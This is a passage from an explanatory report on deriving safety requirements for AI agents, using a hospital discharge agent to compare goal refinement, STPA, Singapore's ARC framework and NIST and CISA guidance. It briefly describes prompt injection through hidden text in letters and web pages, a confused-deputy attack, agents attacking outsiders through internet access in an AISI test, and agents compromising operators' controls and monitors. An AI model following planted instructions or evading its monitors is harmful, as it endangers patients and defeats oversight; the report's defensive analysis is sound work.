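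In its original form, the index measures friction between an agent and its user rather than harm. A patient who accepts a wrong dose within the expected 5 seconds, after one prompt and with full trust, scores only about 0.06, while a patient who answers slowly because she is in the shower scores higher. On the ward, clinicians who sign drafts without reading them would respond quickly and refuse nothing, so the index would be lowest when the danger from careless approval was highest. Almohammadi and colleagues define regret by comparison with a safer alternative, but the formula has no term for how safe that alternative would have been.

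Friction can still be a useful warning. A resident who stops responding may have fallen, and the index can detect the silence when a motion sensor has failed. The hospital could reasonably use the index for this, alongside separate checks for dangerous doses.

The default thresholds are weakly justified. Almohammadi and colleagues support 0.6 with the structure of the formula and prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh losses against gains, but neither implies that particular number. For life-critical uses, they recommend a threshold of 0.4 along with a faster growth rate of 0.25 for persistence. At that rate, the resident's index after five prompts is 0.92 instead of 0.56. The choice of settings therefore determines whether the agent continues or stops, and medication for an elderly person would seem to be life-critical. In the simulation, a threshold of 0.8 was unsafe,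 but only by the method's own measures.

A threshold derived from a safety goal would start from the harm. Let $p$ be the probability that carrying on leads to the harm, $H$ the amount of clinicians' time worth spending to prevent it, and $c$ the time a call to a clinician takes. The agent should call when $pH > c$, or $p > c/H$. If a call takes 5 minutes and the hospital would spend 5,000 minutes of clinicians' time to prevent one serious bleed, the agent should call whenever the probability of such a bleed exceeds 1 in 1,000. To use the regret index for this, the hospital would need records that link index values to injuries or near-misses. Almohammadi and colleagues leave validation against data from real people to future work.

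### Incomplete refinement

A valid derivation can still miss an important danger. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde observe in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* that requirements are often incomplete because engineers fail to anticipate what could go wrong with an over-ideal system. The premise $K_2$ is over-ideal in this way, since many patients forget tablets or stop taking them when they feel better. A proof may even make matters worse if it gives a team confidence in premises that nobody has checked.

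If the premises entail $G$ and a patient still takes the wrong drugs, at least one premise must be false. Investigators can check $G_1$, $G_2$, $G_3$, $K_1$ and $K_2$ until they find it. If they had only a list of desirable properties, the cause might not be on the list. Obstacle analysis applies the same reasoning before anyone is hurt, by looking for ways each premise could fail.

A goal model can also reveal gaps in the software. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) models the open-source agent framework ZeroClaw in i\*, a notation that links tasks to the goals they help or hinder. Yu looked for tasks that serve one of the agent's functions and also affect a quality such as security or cost, then searched 200 source files for code that protects that quality. Yu found no code for two safeguards required by the model, a guard against malicious prompts and an audit trail of the agent's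 actions. The first gap may be only partial, because Yu also reports that the latest version added some defences against prompt injection.

Yu found other safeguards scattered across the code. The framework had a module for human approval, but it contained only one of the 17 files that dealt with approvals. Three different pieces of code checked whether the agent stayed inside its permitted folders, so a programmer who fixed a flaw in one could easily leave it in the others. The discharge agent's integrator could run a similar check by listing every place in the code that enforces $R_2$. But Yu's evidence comes from a single framework, and Yu accepts that other analysts might have drawn the model differently.

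These replies don't help with harms that $G$ doesn't cover. A leaked diagnosis doesn't contradict any premise about medication, so the hospital would need a separate goal to prevent it. Hazard analysis, which starts from dangerous states of the system, is a better way to find such omissions.

### Conflicting goals

Goals can also conflict, and logic doesn't determine which one should take priority. Suppose people in the emergency department are waiting for beds, so the hospital adds a goal that every patient due for discharge leaves by noon. The new goal contradicts $G_1$ because some medication conflicts take until evening to resolve.

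KAOS at least exposes the contradiction before a nurse has to deal with it just before noon, because the goals fail its consistency condition. The engineer then has to return the choice to people with the authority to make it. A rule that safety always comes before efficiency wouldn't settle this case, because the patient waiting for a bed may also come to harm. The hospital could instead weaken both goals by keeping patients with an unresolved conflict over a high-risk drug past noon, and discharging the others on time with a call from a pharmacist the same day.

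Safeguards can conflict with an agent's usefulness in the same way. In Yu's models, a sandbox that limits which files, commands and websites an agent can use makes it more secure but less capable, and a filter for malicious prompts can make the agent harder to use by blocking harmless ones. If the sandbox blocked a pharmacy's new web address, the medication agent would see only one list and find no conflicts. The integrator should therefore make the agent stop and tell a clinician when it can't retrieve a list.

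Arora and colleagues' policy contains a less obvious conflict between protecting privacy and investigating harm. The agent deletes its working memory of a patient's chart and notes when the episode of care closes. But if the patient bleeds a week later, investigators may need to know what the agent had read and how it used it. The policy requires a log of every access to data, which would show that the agent opened the pharmacy's record, but perhaps not what the record contained at the time. The hospital could keep an encrypted copy of the working memory for 90 days and let only investigators open it. Patients would lose a little privacy, and the hospital would have to tell them so.

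## Deriving requirements from hazards

Hazard analysis works back from dangerous states of the system to the actions that could cause them, so it can reveal harms that the hospital's medication goal leaves out. Safety engineers use one form of it, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in aviation, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI.

### The four steps of STPA

STPA is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, and that parts can interact dangerously even when none has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which used engines to slow its descent. Sensors in its legs were supposed to report touchdown so the software could shut the engines down. But unfolding the legs also produced false signals, so the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Such signals were normal for those sensors, but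 the software's requirements didn't mention them.

An analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. The analysts then list hazards, which are system states that would lead to these losses in some worst-case environment. They leave out causes at this stage and choose states that designers can control. The engineers of a nuclear plant can't change the wind, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For example, "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards".

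In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. It sends control actions to whatever it controls, receives feedback, and decides what to do using a process model, its picture of the current situation. The diagram alone may show that a controller lacks the feedback it needs to act safely.

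The third step is to work out how each control action could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen and illustrate them with an airliner's automatic brakes. The last column of the table lists the requirement derived from each unsafe action.

| How the action is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller doesn't brake after landing, although the crew has armed it | It must brake after landing when armed |
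| Given wrongly | It brakes during a normal take-off | It must not brake during a normal take-off |
| Mistimed | It brakes too late after touchdown | It must brake within a set number of seconds of touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It stops braking before the plane has slowed to taxiing speed | It must keep braking until the plane reaches taxiing speed |

Braking is dangerous only in some circumstances, so "the controller brakes" can't be turned into a useful requirement without adding context, such as "during a normal take-off". The method doesn't supply the number of seconds, which engineers have to work out from the length of the runway and the speed of the plane.

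In the fourth step, analysts look for scenarios that could lead to an unsafe action or prevent a safe one from taking effect. For example, a wheel's speed may briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the controller treats the plane as stopped and doesn't brake. An engineer could then require the controller to confirm a stop using a second sensor. Analysts who care about security also consider how an attacker could forge the feedback or block the command.

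Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causal scenarios the others found and many more, at a lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so comparisons by independent teams would be more convincing.

### From an injured worker to a speed limit

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to robots that carry goods around a warehouse among people, at up to 2 metres per second. Negri, who leads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, presented the work at an MIT workshop in March 2026. The table shows two chains that start from the same loss.

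| Stage | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A robot injures or kills a worker | A robot injures or kills a worker |
| Hazard | The robot touches a worker or comes very close | The robot moves at speed near people |
| System constraint | Its distance from any person must always exceed its braking distance | It must not exceed 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person, or 0.5 m/s within 1 m |
| Unsafe control action | It gives no stop command when a person is within braking distance | It slows only to 1.5 m/s when a person is within 2 m |
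| Causal scenario | A passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, and a worker steps into the blind spot | A zone designed for 20 robots holds 50, and processing delays rise from 22 to 180 milliseconds |
| Controller requirement | Issue the stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting the person in 95 per cent of cases, and always within 150 | If sensor data is unfamiliar or degraded, slow to 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds |

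The method can turn a vague wish to protect workers into a speed limit that an inspector could check with a radar gun. Each row refers back to the row above, so a reader can also check whether the last row achieves what the third one requires, and in both chains it does not.

The requirement in the distance chain takes effect too late. A robot's stopping distance depends on its speed $v$, its reaction time $t$ and its deceleration $a$:

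$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. From 2 m/s, it needs 1 metre to brake, and a delay of 150 milliseconds adds another 0.3 metres. It therefore has to detect the worker at least 1.3 metres away, or further if the worker is walking towards it. But the requirement measures the delay from when the robot detects a person within braking distance, and by then the robot has already violated the constraint. Meeting the requirement can make an injury less severe, but to satisfy the constraint, the robot has to start responding earlier.

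The speed chain has a larger gap. Its only controller requirement applies when the sensor data is unfamiliar or degraded, so a robot with normal sensor data isn't required to slow down for a worker 2 metres away. Yet Negri lists the failure to reduce speed near people among the nine unsafe actions. Reversing that entry would have given the missing requirement that the controller must reduce speed to 1.0 m/s whenever a person is within 2 metres.

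Some of the numbers also lack justification. One of Negri's eight requirements is that the robot's perception detect at least 98 per cent of hazards across 50,000 scenarios. That allows up to 1,000 misses, even though the distance constraint applies "at all times". Someone has to argue that those misses are tolerable, and STPA doesn't provide that argument.

Negri proposes a runtime supervisor, software that monitors the robot's perception and can slow or stop the robot. Negri counts all eight requirements as satisfied by this design, which was still only a plan. As of March 2026, Amazon had not scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots or the six-month trial with 120 that would follow.

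### The discharge agent in four steps

The hospital might start with three losses: a patient suffers an injury after going home, an outsider learns a patient's diagnosis, or someone in the emergency department deteriorates while waiting for a bed. The corresponding hazards are:

- A patient leaves with wrong or missing medication instructions.
- Someone with no right to see a patient's record has access to it.
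- A patient who is ready to leave still occupies a bed.

These hazards belong to a system that includes the ward's staff, so a faulty draft awaiting a signature is a cause of the first hazard rather than a hazard itself, because a clinician can still correct it. An integrator that analysed only its software would treat the draft as the hazard, because the integrator has no control over what happens to the draft next.

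In the control structure, managers set staffing levels for the clinicians. Clinicians sign or reject drafts and can override the orchestrator, which directs the three sub-agents. Flags and drafts travel back up as feedback. Drawing this structure shows that a clinician sees the draft but not when the medication agent last read the pharmacy's record, so she can't tell whether the medication list used for the draft is a week old.

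For the third step, suppose the hospital lets the orchestrator put a discharge on hold while a medication conflict is unresolved, a power it lacks in Arora and colleagues' design.

| How the hold is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Requirement for the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It places no hold when the lists conflict | Place a hold whenever the lists conflict |
| Given wrongly | It places a hold because one list uses a brand name and the other a generic name for the same drug and dose | Don't place a hold over a difference in names alone |
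| Mistimed | It places the hold after the patient has left | Complete the comparison before the patient leaves |
| Stopped too soon | It lifts the hold when a clinician opens the warning | Keep the hold until a clinician records a decision |
| Applied too long | It keeps the hold after the clinician has decided | Lift the hold within five minutes of the decision |

The fourth step is to explain how a hold might be missing. The medication agent could be reading yesterday's copy of the pharmacy list and wrongly conclude that the lists agree. Hidden text in an insurer's letter could make it treat the conflict as already resolved by a doctor. Or the orchestrator could place the hold, but the ward's discharge screen might never show it. Each cause needs a different requirement. These could be that the orchestrator treats any list more than an hour old as missing, that only a clinician's login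 can close a conflict, and that the screen must acknowledge every hold. Negri's robots need the same kind of acknowledgement, and resend a safety command if none arrives within 10 milliseconds.

Clinicians are controllers too, and "the clinician signs a draft that differs from the current orders" is an unsafe control action. Reversing it gives the rule that clinicians must not sign such a draft, which they all already know. The scenarios are more useful because they explain why a clinician might sign anyway. She might be tired, she might have seen a long run of correct drafts, or the screen might show a green tick that suggests someone has already checked this one. The hospital could address the last cause by removing the tick.

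### Comparison with goal refinement

Goal refinement starts with what has to be achieved, so it quickly produced the requirement that every patient leave with instructions, even if the agent is out of service. It also exposed the assumption that patients take what the instructions specify. An STPA team that limited its system boundary to the hospital could easily overlook patients forgetting their tablets. The team could include the patient as a controller with her own process model, but only if it thought to do so.

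STPA is better at finding problems of timing and excess. Suppose the lists agree at noon, a doctor changes a dose at three, and the patient leaves at five with the old instructions. The goal that a clinician resolve every conflict before the patient leaves covers this case in principle, but deriving that goal wouldn't prompt an engineer to think of it. An analyst filling in STPA's "mistimed" row has to consider comparisons that happen too early as well as too late. The "applied too long" row also directs the analyst to the patient waiting for a bed, whom the medication goal doesn't cover.

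STPA has no equivalent of the entailment check, so a complete table can still leave out something essential. The two methods can be combined by testing whether requirements from STPA entail a goal. For the goal that no patient leaves with an unresolved conflict, the premises would be:

- The orchestrator places a hold whenever the lists conflict.
- The hold remains until a clinician resolves the conflict.
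- No patient leaves during a hold.

Together these premises entail the goal. The third isn't in the table because it concerns what the ward's staff do. Without it, the hold only displays a message. The first premise again assumes that the medication agent notices every conflict.

Both methods miss harms that nobody included at the start. STPA makes this somewhat less likely because analysts ask every group with a stake in the system what they could lose, and a patient on the panel would probably mention privacy.

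### Applying STPA to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon published three early case studies in 2024, on linear regression, reinforcement learning and generative models. They found that STPA's main steps carried over to AI with a few adaptations. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts must reinterpret the steps for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because STPA assumes that a controller has a control algorithm they can examine for mistakes. Nobody wrote down the rules that a trained neural network follows, so an engineer can do little with the finding that its algorithm is flawed.

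*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) applies STPA to loss of control of AI systems. It argues that STPA can identify risky scenarios that aren't obvious, so that analysts can develop constraints against them. It also notes that the hazards and scenarios depend on each system's details. A general analysis is therefore a starting point, and a hospital would have to repeat the steps for its own ward before adopting the constraints.

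Turning a hazard into a requirement can produce a rule that nobody can check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), for example, includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. This is a sensible goal, but nobody can measure a model's actual capabilities with certainty, so an inspector couldn't tell whether a developer had complied. A checkable version might require the developer to repeat its capability tests before giving the model any new permission, and to withhold the permission if the results exceed the level that the safeguards can handle.

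*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) argues that developers need a systematic method of finding hazards to reach high assurance in a safety case, because otherwise they can't be confident that they have found every significant risk. This seems right, though a systematic method can still miss some. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Had Google known from the start about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google can easily spare that much engineering time, but a hospital with a dozen small agents could hardly spend five months on each.

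### Starting from what an agent can do

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) developed a quicker approach, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) consider assessing every agent in detail unsustainable in the long run. ARC instead starts from a standard list of capabilities, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments, and links each to known risks and controls. Risks from an agent's components and design apply to every system as a baseline. GovTech's *Interactive Risk Register* contains 46 risks and 88 controls. Singapore's national framework for AI agents refers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

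Khoo and colleagues demonstrate the method on a hypothetical agent called Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports. The table shows one complete mapping, with the controls GovTech Singapore recommends. Level 0 controls are mandatory, and organisations should adopt or adapt those at level 1. Level 2 controls are for high-risk systems.

| Part of the mapping | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Internet and search access |
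| Failure mode | External manipulation |
| Risk | A malicious website contains hidden instructions that the agent follows |
| Possible results | Any of the framework's security or safety hazards |
| Assessment for Researcher | Impact 4 out of 5, likelihood 5 out of 5 |
| Thresholds | Impact 3, likelihood 4, so the team must act |
| Level 0 controls | Use a structured search interface instead of copying whole web pages; filter inputs for prompt injection |
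| Level 1 control | Give priority to results from verified, high-quality sites |

Of the 38 risks that apply to Researcher, ten exceed the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. A developer could probably work through such a list in a few days.

ARC helps with two of the discharge agent's actions that Arora and colleagues' permission tiers leave out, filing insurance requests and booking appointments. If the hospital lets the agent file insurance requests on its own, the agent gains the capability for official communication, which means representing an organisation to outsiders without human oversight. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* explains that a capability belongs to the whole system even if only one sub-agent has it. The risk is that the agent makes inaccurate statements, and GovTech Singapore recommends templates and human approval of sensitive messages. Booking appointments would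 count as a business transaction, which has its own risks. Drafting instructions for a clinician to send is not official communication, so the risks of official communication don't apply to it.

This last result is less reassuring than it sounds because ARC focuses mainly on the agent. It includes human approval as a control but, unlike STPA, doesn't examine why a clinician might approve a bad draft. ARC also uses "hazard" to mean the resulting impact rather than the dangerous state that precedes it, which makes it easier to overlook the moment when someone could still intervene.

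The thresholds also need care, because in the worked example a risk has to reach both before the team must act. A fatal bleed with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would be left off the list, while a moderate nuisance that happened every week would stay on it. A hospital could fix this by ignoring likelihood for any risk that could kill someone. STPA avoids the problem by considering the worst case, but it gives the hospital a longer list and little guidance on what is probable.

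Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. This keeps the register manageable but leaves out dangers that nobody has seen yet. They acknowledge that two capabilities can combine to create a new risk, which an organisation has to look for separately. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated ARC empirically. ARC is a good way for a hospital to screen its many agents before applying STPA to the few that could seriously injure someone.

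### When nobody can list the hazards in advance

The main objection to deriving requirements from hazards is that an open-ended agent can fail in ways nobody foresaw. Negri makes a similar point about older safety standards, which assume that engineers can fully specify a machine's behaviour and list its faults. If the hospital can't list everything that might go wrong, its requirements will cover only the failures it thought of.

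STPA's defenders can reply that a constraint on an action doesn't depend on a list of causes. The sending tool that refuses unsigned messages works the same way whether the agent has misread a chart, followed an attacker's instructions or developed a goal of its own. An agent can fail for countless reasons, but it can affect the ward only through its tools, which the hospital can list. Leveson and Thomas also call STPA's list of four ways an action can be unsafe "provably complete".

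That completeness covers the types of unsafe action but not the contexts that make them dangerous. An analyst can know that a hold might come too late and still not think of the dose that changes at three in the afternoon.

A safety constraint can be written without knowing what might cause a violation, but enforcing it may require that knowledge. "Keep away from people" covers workers in yellow vests, even if nobody thought of vests. But in one of Negri's scenarios, the training data doesn't prepare the robot's perception for workers dressed that way, so the robot doesn't stop. No part has broken, but the constraint fails because the robot can only obey it by recognising people. A cap on the motor's speed would still work because it doesn't depend on recognising anyone. On the ward, the sending tool resembles the speed cap, while "place a hold whenever the lists conflict" depends on the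 agent's perception.

The reply also weakens as tools become more general. A tool that books clinic appointments can do only a few harmful things, and the hospital can set limits on each. Using a tool that runs any code or visits any website formally counts as a single action, but its possible effects are almost unlimited, and a rule like "Don't run harmful code" only restates the problem. In AISI's July test, the agents that attacked outsiders did so through open internet access. A complete list of their tools would have included that access as a single entry, which would not have helped identify the possible attacks.

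So the objection holds for general tools but mostly not for narrow ones, which gives the hospital a reason to choose narrow tools. It could replace web access with a connection to the insurers' portals, and a database login with a tool that can read one patient's chart at a time. If a task needs a general tool, the hospital can limit it, for example by running the agent's code on a machine with no network connection and no patient records. These restrictions will make the agent less useful, and someone will have to repeat the third and fourth steps each time the hospital gives it a new tool.

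## Who sets the requirements and what they ask for

A hospital that has derived its own requirements for the discharge agent will also find requirements published by government agencies, industry coalitions, researchers and AI developers. Few of these have the force of law, so before adopting one, the hospital should know who wrote it, on what authority, and whose problems they had in mind.

### From a concept paper to ten tenets

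NIST's work on agent identity shows how requirements come about. It began at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds sample security systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sought public comment from 5 February to 2 April on how organisations should identify agents and control their access.

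Some of their questions remain hard, such as how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Another is whether a user may see everything an agent produces by combining sources. For example, a clerk on the ward might be allowed to see appointment times and clinic names, but an agent that combined the two could reveal that a patient has cancer.

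The concept paper also narrowed the range of likely answers. Booth and colleagues proposed applying existing identity standards, such as OAuth, which lets one service give another limited access without handing over a password. They focused on agents inside an organisation and excluded external agents from untrusted sources. The three possible uses they listed were office work, security and software development. A patient's own AI assistant that asks a hospital ward for her discharge letter would probably fall outside the project.

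NIST received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update. SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, asked for a record that links each agent to its owner, its permitted abilities and, through a chain of delegation, a responsible legal person. Persona, a company that verifies people's identities, argued that agent security starts with verifying human identity, according to Wilkinson's (2026) summary of its comments, *Our comments to NIST*. Both companies recommended something close to what they sell. They may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same advice from someone with nothing to gain.

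In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* used the comments to describe five bad habits: sharing passwords with agents, giving them keys that never expire, granting them too much access, running them under a user's own account, and relying too heavily on human approval. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development and operations.

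The ten tenets followed on 27 October. Booth wrote them with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. By then the scope had widened to include consumers' agents. The table lists the tenets' requirements from Biometric Update's summary, which doesn't number the tenets, and sorts each requirement by whether it would still apply if the technique changed.

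| What the tenets ask for | Requirement or design choice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | Requirement | Otherwise nobody can tell the agent's actions from a clinician's |
| The identity traces back to whoever launched the agent | Requirement | An injured patient needs someone to hold to account |
| Access is minimal and revocable | Requirement | This limits the damage from any kind of failure |
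| Access is temporary | Design choice | A narrow permission that the hospital reviews often might protect patients as well |
| People take part when the stakes rise | Requirement | It holds for any agent, but someone has to define the stakes |
| The agent's permissions stay separate from its decisions about what to try | Design choice | This is one way to stop an agent from widening its own access |
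| Access decisions are deterministic, so the same request under the same rules gets the same answer | Design choice | This makes the rules easier to test |
| The agent can't alter the record of its actions | Requirement | Investigators can't rely on a record that the agent could have changed |
| The record shows signs of any tampering | Design choice | A second copy held elsewhere could serve the same purpose |

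The design choices matter most in combination. Biometric Update gives the example of a "confused deputy" attack, in which an attacker tricks a program into using access that the attacker lacks. Suppose an insurer's letter contains hidden instructions for the payer and scheduling agent to fetch another patient's chart. Under the tenets, the agent carries only the authority a clinician delegated for the first patient, and its own access covers only that patient's records. A separate program checks the request against fixed rules, so it blocks the request even if the language model follows the hidden instructions.

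NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet, so a hospital can't buy a product that satisfies all ten. The NCCoE plans to address this with demonstrations, followed by a practice guide with example systems, build details and lessons from its laboratories. It will build the examples from commercially available technology, so the guide could include products from some companies that commented on the project. NIST states that naming a product doesn't imply endorsement, but buyers may well read it as one.

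### Ten practices for incidents

NIST, NSA and CISA had published their ten practices for incidents on 16 October. They wrote them for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" (CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The agencies say the practices can also apply to deployers such as the hospital. The National Law Review lists the practices by stage.

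| Stage | Practice | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls | Let agents reach only listed sites, through a monitored gateway |
| Prepare | 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready | Hold drills and score incidents by severity |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent strays |
| Detect | 4. Test and secure the monitors | Keep agents away from the monitoring logs |
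| Respond | 5. Collect and analyse evidence | Keep the model's weights and the tool calls that the system rejected |
| Respond | 6. Limit or shut down the activity | Pause similar agents and revoke stolen credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Notify third parties even if they weren't the final target |
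| Report | 9. Notify the government | Share near-misses with NIST and NSA |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

The agencies expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls frequently, so they want operators to test the monitors as well as the agents. They also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts or resumes. This makes those leaders clearly responsible for the decision but sets no limit on the risk, so a company with reckless leaders could still meet the requirement.

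The practices apply to control incidents, in which an agent compromises its operator's controls without instruction from the operator or an attacker. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system. The agencies' examples include moving machinery without authority, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

The same wrong dose on the ward could be classified in three ways. It is a control incident if the medication agent changes a standing order on its own initiative, which its policy forbids. It is a cybersecurity incident if the agent changes the order because someone hid an instruction in a discharge note. It is neither if the agent stays within its powers but makes a mistake merging two lists.

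The National Law Review expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A hospital shouldn't rely on these categories to decide who gets told about an incident. Its contract with the integrator should require a report whenever the agent contributes to a wrong dose, whatever the cause. If the contract required reports only of control incidents, the integrator could stay silent about the planted instruction and the bad merge.

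NIST may address the cases that the definition leaves out. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering a two-part update of its main guide to incident response. One part would deal with cybersecurity incidents, and the other with misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm, which would include the bad merge.

### The complaint on behalf of victims

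Parnes argues that the practices neglect the organisations that agents attack. By his account, four leading AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and about half of these reached an outside party. He estimates that the true total is probably more than 80. None of the outside victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so none was part of the practices' main audience.

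Parnes's most useful evidence concerns delay. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm another. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. A victim that did so would have had six days left to secure its evidence in the Australian case, and would already have lost it in Google's. He therefore wants potential victims to keep logs for longer and to arrange notification terms with every vendor. He also wants them to monitor the accounts and access tokens that agents use, which are missing from the practices' list of what to monitor.

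Parnes has a commercial interest in this advice because he co-founded Mitiga, a cloud security company, and is its chief operating officer. Such companies can sell much of the monitoring he recommends. But anyone can check the dates of the disclosures, and the case for keeping logs longer doesn't depend on who makes it.

The complaint is partly overstated. Under Practice 8, developers are asked to notify third parties and share timelines and transcripts with them, so the agencies did consider victims, but they gave victims little advice on protecting themselves. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST has said that later phases may address agentic AI, and Parnes acknowledges this. That is a partial answer at best, because a hospital still has to write its own instructions in the meantime.

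### Other setters and their authority

Singapore's government convened the meeting that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its companion report on agents identifies ten "foundational principles" and arranges them by stage:

- Design and development: least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.
- Testing and deployment: validated deployment, resistance to attack and stability among multiple agents.
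- Operation: assurance while the agent runs, the ability to interrupt it, legibility (people can follow what it is doing) and human oversight.

For each principle, the companion report describes the rules in places such as the US, China, Singapore and the EU, along with industry's technical practices. The evidence for the principles is least mature for multi-agent systems and agent supply chains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Its authority comes from its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. By themselves, the principles resemble the headings of IEC 62443, since a name like "multi-agent stability" doesn't specify what any particular party should do.

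Industry sets requirements through bodies such as the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project with contributors from leading technology companies. Coalition for Secure AI (2025) published three principles, which say that agents should be governed by accountable humans, bounded and resilient, and transparent and verifiable. Its practical advice includes deciding in advance whether a failing agent should halt or fall back on a few predictable functions. On the ward, an agent that lost its connection to the pharmacy could still retrieve appointment times but should stop comparing medication lists.

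Among developers, OpenAI made an early attempt in 2023 with the white paper by Shavit and colleagues. It proposed seven practices:

- check that the agent suits the task
- limit its actions and require approval for some of them
- set safe default behaviour
- make its activity legible
- monitor it automatically
- make its actions attributable
- keep the ability to interrupt it

Shavit and colleagues offered these as building blocks and listed questions to answer before codifying them, which they thought developers shouldn't answer alone. One question is how responsibility should shift with the setting. They suggest that if a hospital deploys an agent that makes diagnoses, more responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses it, while the maker of a consumer app may carry more when patients use it by themselves. Giving the doctor more responsibility is reasonable only if the doctor has the time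 and information to catch the agent's mistakes.

More recent company rules are closer to operating instructions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to test agents continually, including after every model update, and to keep applying all their traditional security controls. Customers can ignore this advice unless a contract requires them to follow it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures concern how a company governs itself, and they give a hospital nothing to enforce if an agent drafts the wrong dose.

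Voluntary requirements can still have legal consequences. The National Law Review expects the ten incident practices to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, which could matter in court. Purchasers can make practices binding sooner by writing them into contracts. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted contracts to cover incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. Once a hospital's contract includes a practice, the integrator has to follow it even if no government requires it.

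### Five requirements that recur

These documents have different origins but share many requirements. The table compares them on five requirements, and its last row shows how binding each document is.

| Requirement | NIST tenets | US incident practices | Singapore companion report | Coalition for Secure AI | Shavit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | Minimal, temporary access | Least privilege | Least privilege | Access tied to a specific purpose | Limits on actions |
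| Approval of consequential actions | People take part when stakes rise | Leaders approve runs | Human oversight | Human review above a risk threshold | Approval of some actions |
| Ability to stop the agent | Revocable access | Automatic shutdown | Interruptibility | Halting as a planned response to failure | Interruptibility |
| Attribution to an accountable party | Traceable to whoever launched it | Not a separate practice | Traceable identity | Shared accountability, agreed beforehand | At least one accountable person or organisation |
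| Records the agent can't alter | Tamper-evident trail | Tamper-resistant logs | Auditability | Immutable logs | Legible activity, a weaker demand |
| Force | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance | Research consensus | Industry advice | Proposal for discussion |

None of the five documents binds the hospital. The EU AI Act will require human oversight and logging for high-risk systems, but not before December 2027.

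Similar words in the table can refer to different requirements. Revoking an agent's access stops it from doing anything new on the hospital's systems, but may leave a message in a queue that another program will send. Shutting down the agent may leave its access tokens valid, so an attacker could use them. The hospital needs to do both, and then check what the agent had already started.

### Where the setters disagree

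The sharpest disagreement is over human approval. Shavit and colleagues include it among their practices, and the discharge agent's design depends on it. But the Coalition for Secure AI argues that people shouldn't approve every action, because constant requests slow the agent down and tire the people who answer them until the safeguard becomes "security theater". NIST makes a similar point about consent fatigue, which it compares to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person approves one without thinking.

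Neither side wants a clinician to approve each reading of a chart, and both would involve people in high-risk decisions. They differ over which decisions need human involvement. Enterprise Security Tech describes another approach, in which organisations start agents on low-risk tasks and extend their autonomy as security controls mature. This would suit scheduling on the ward but suits medication less well, because a long run of correct drafts also leads clinicians to stop reading them.

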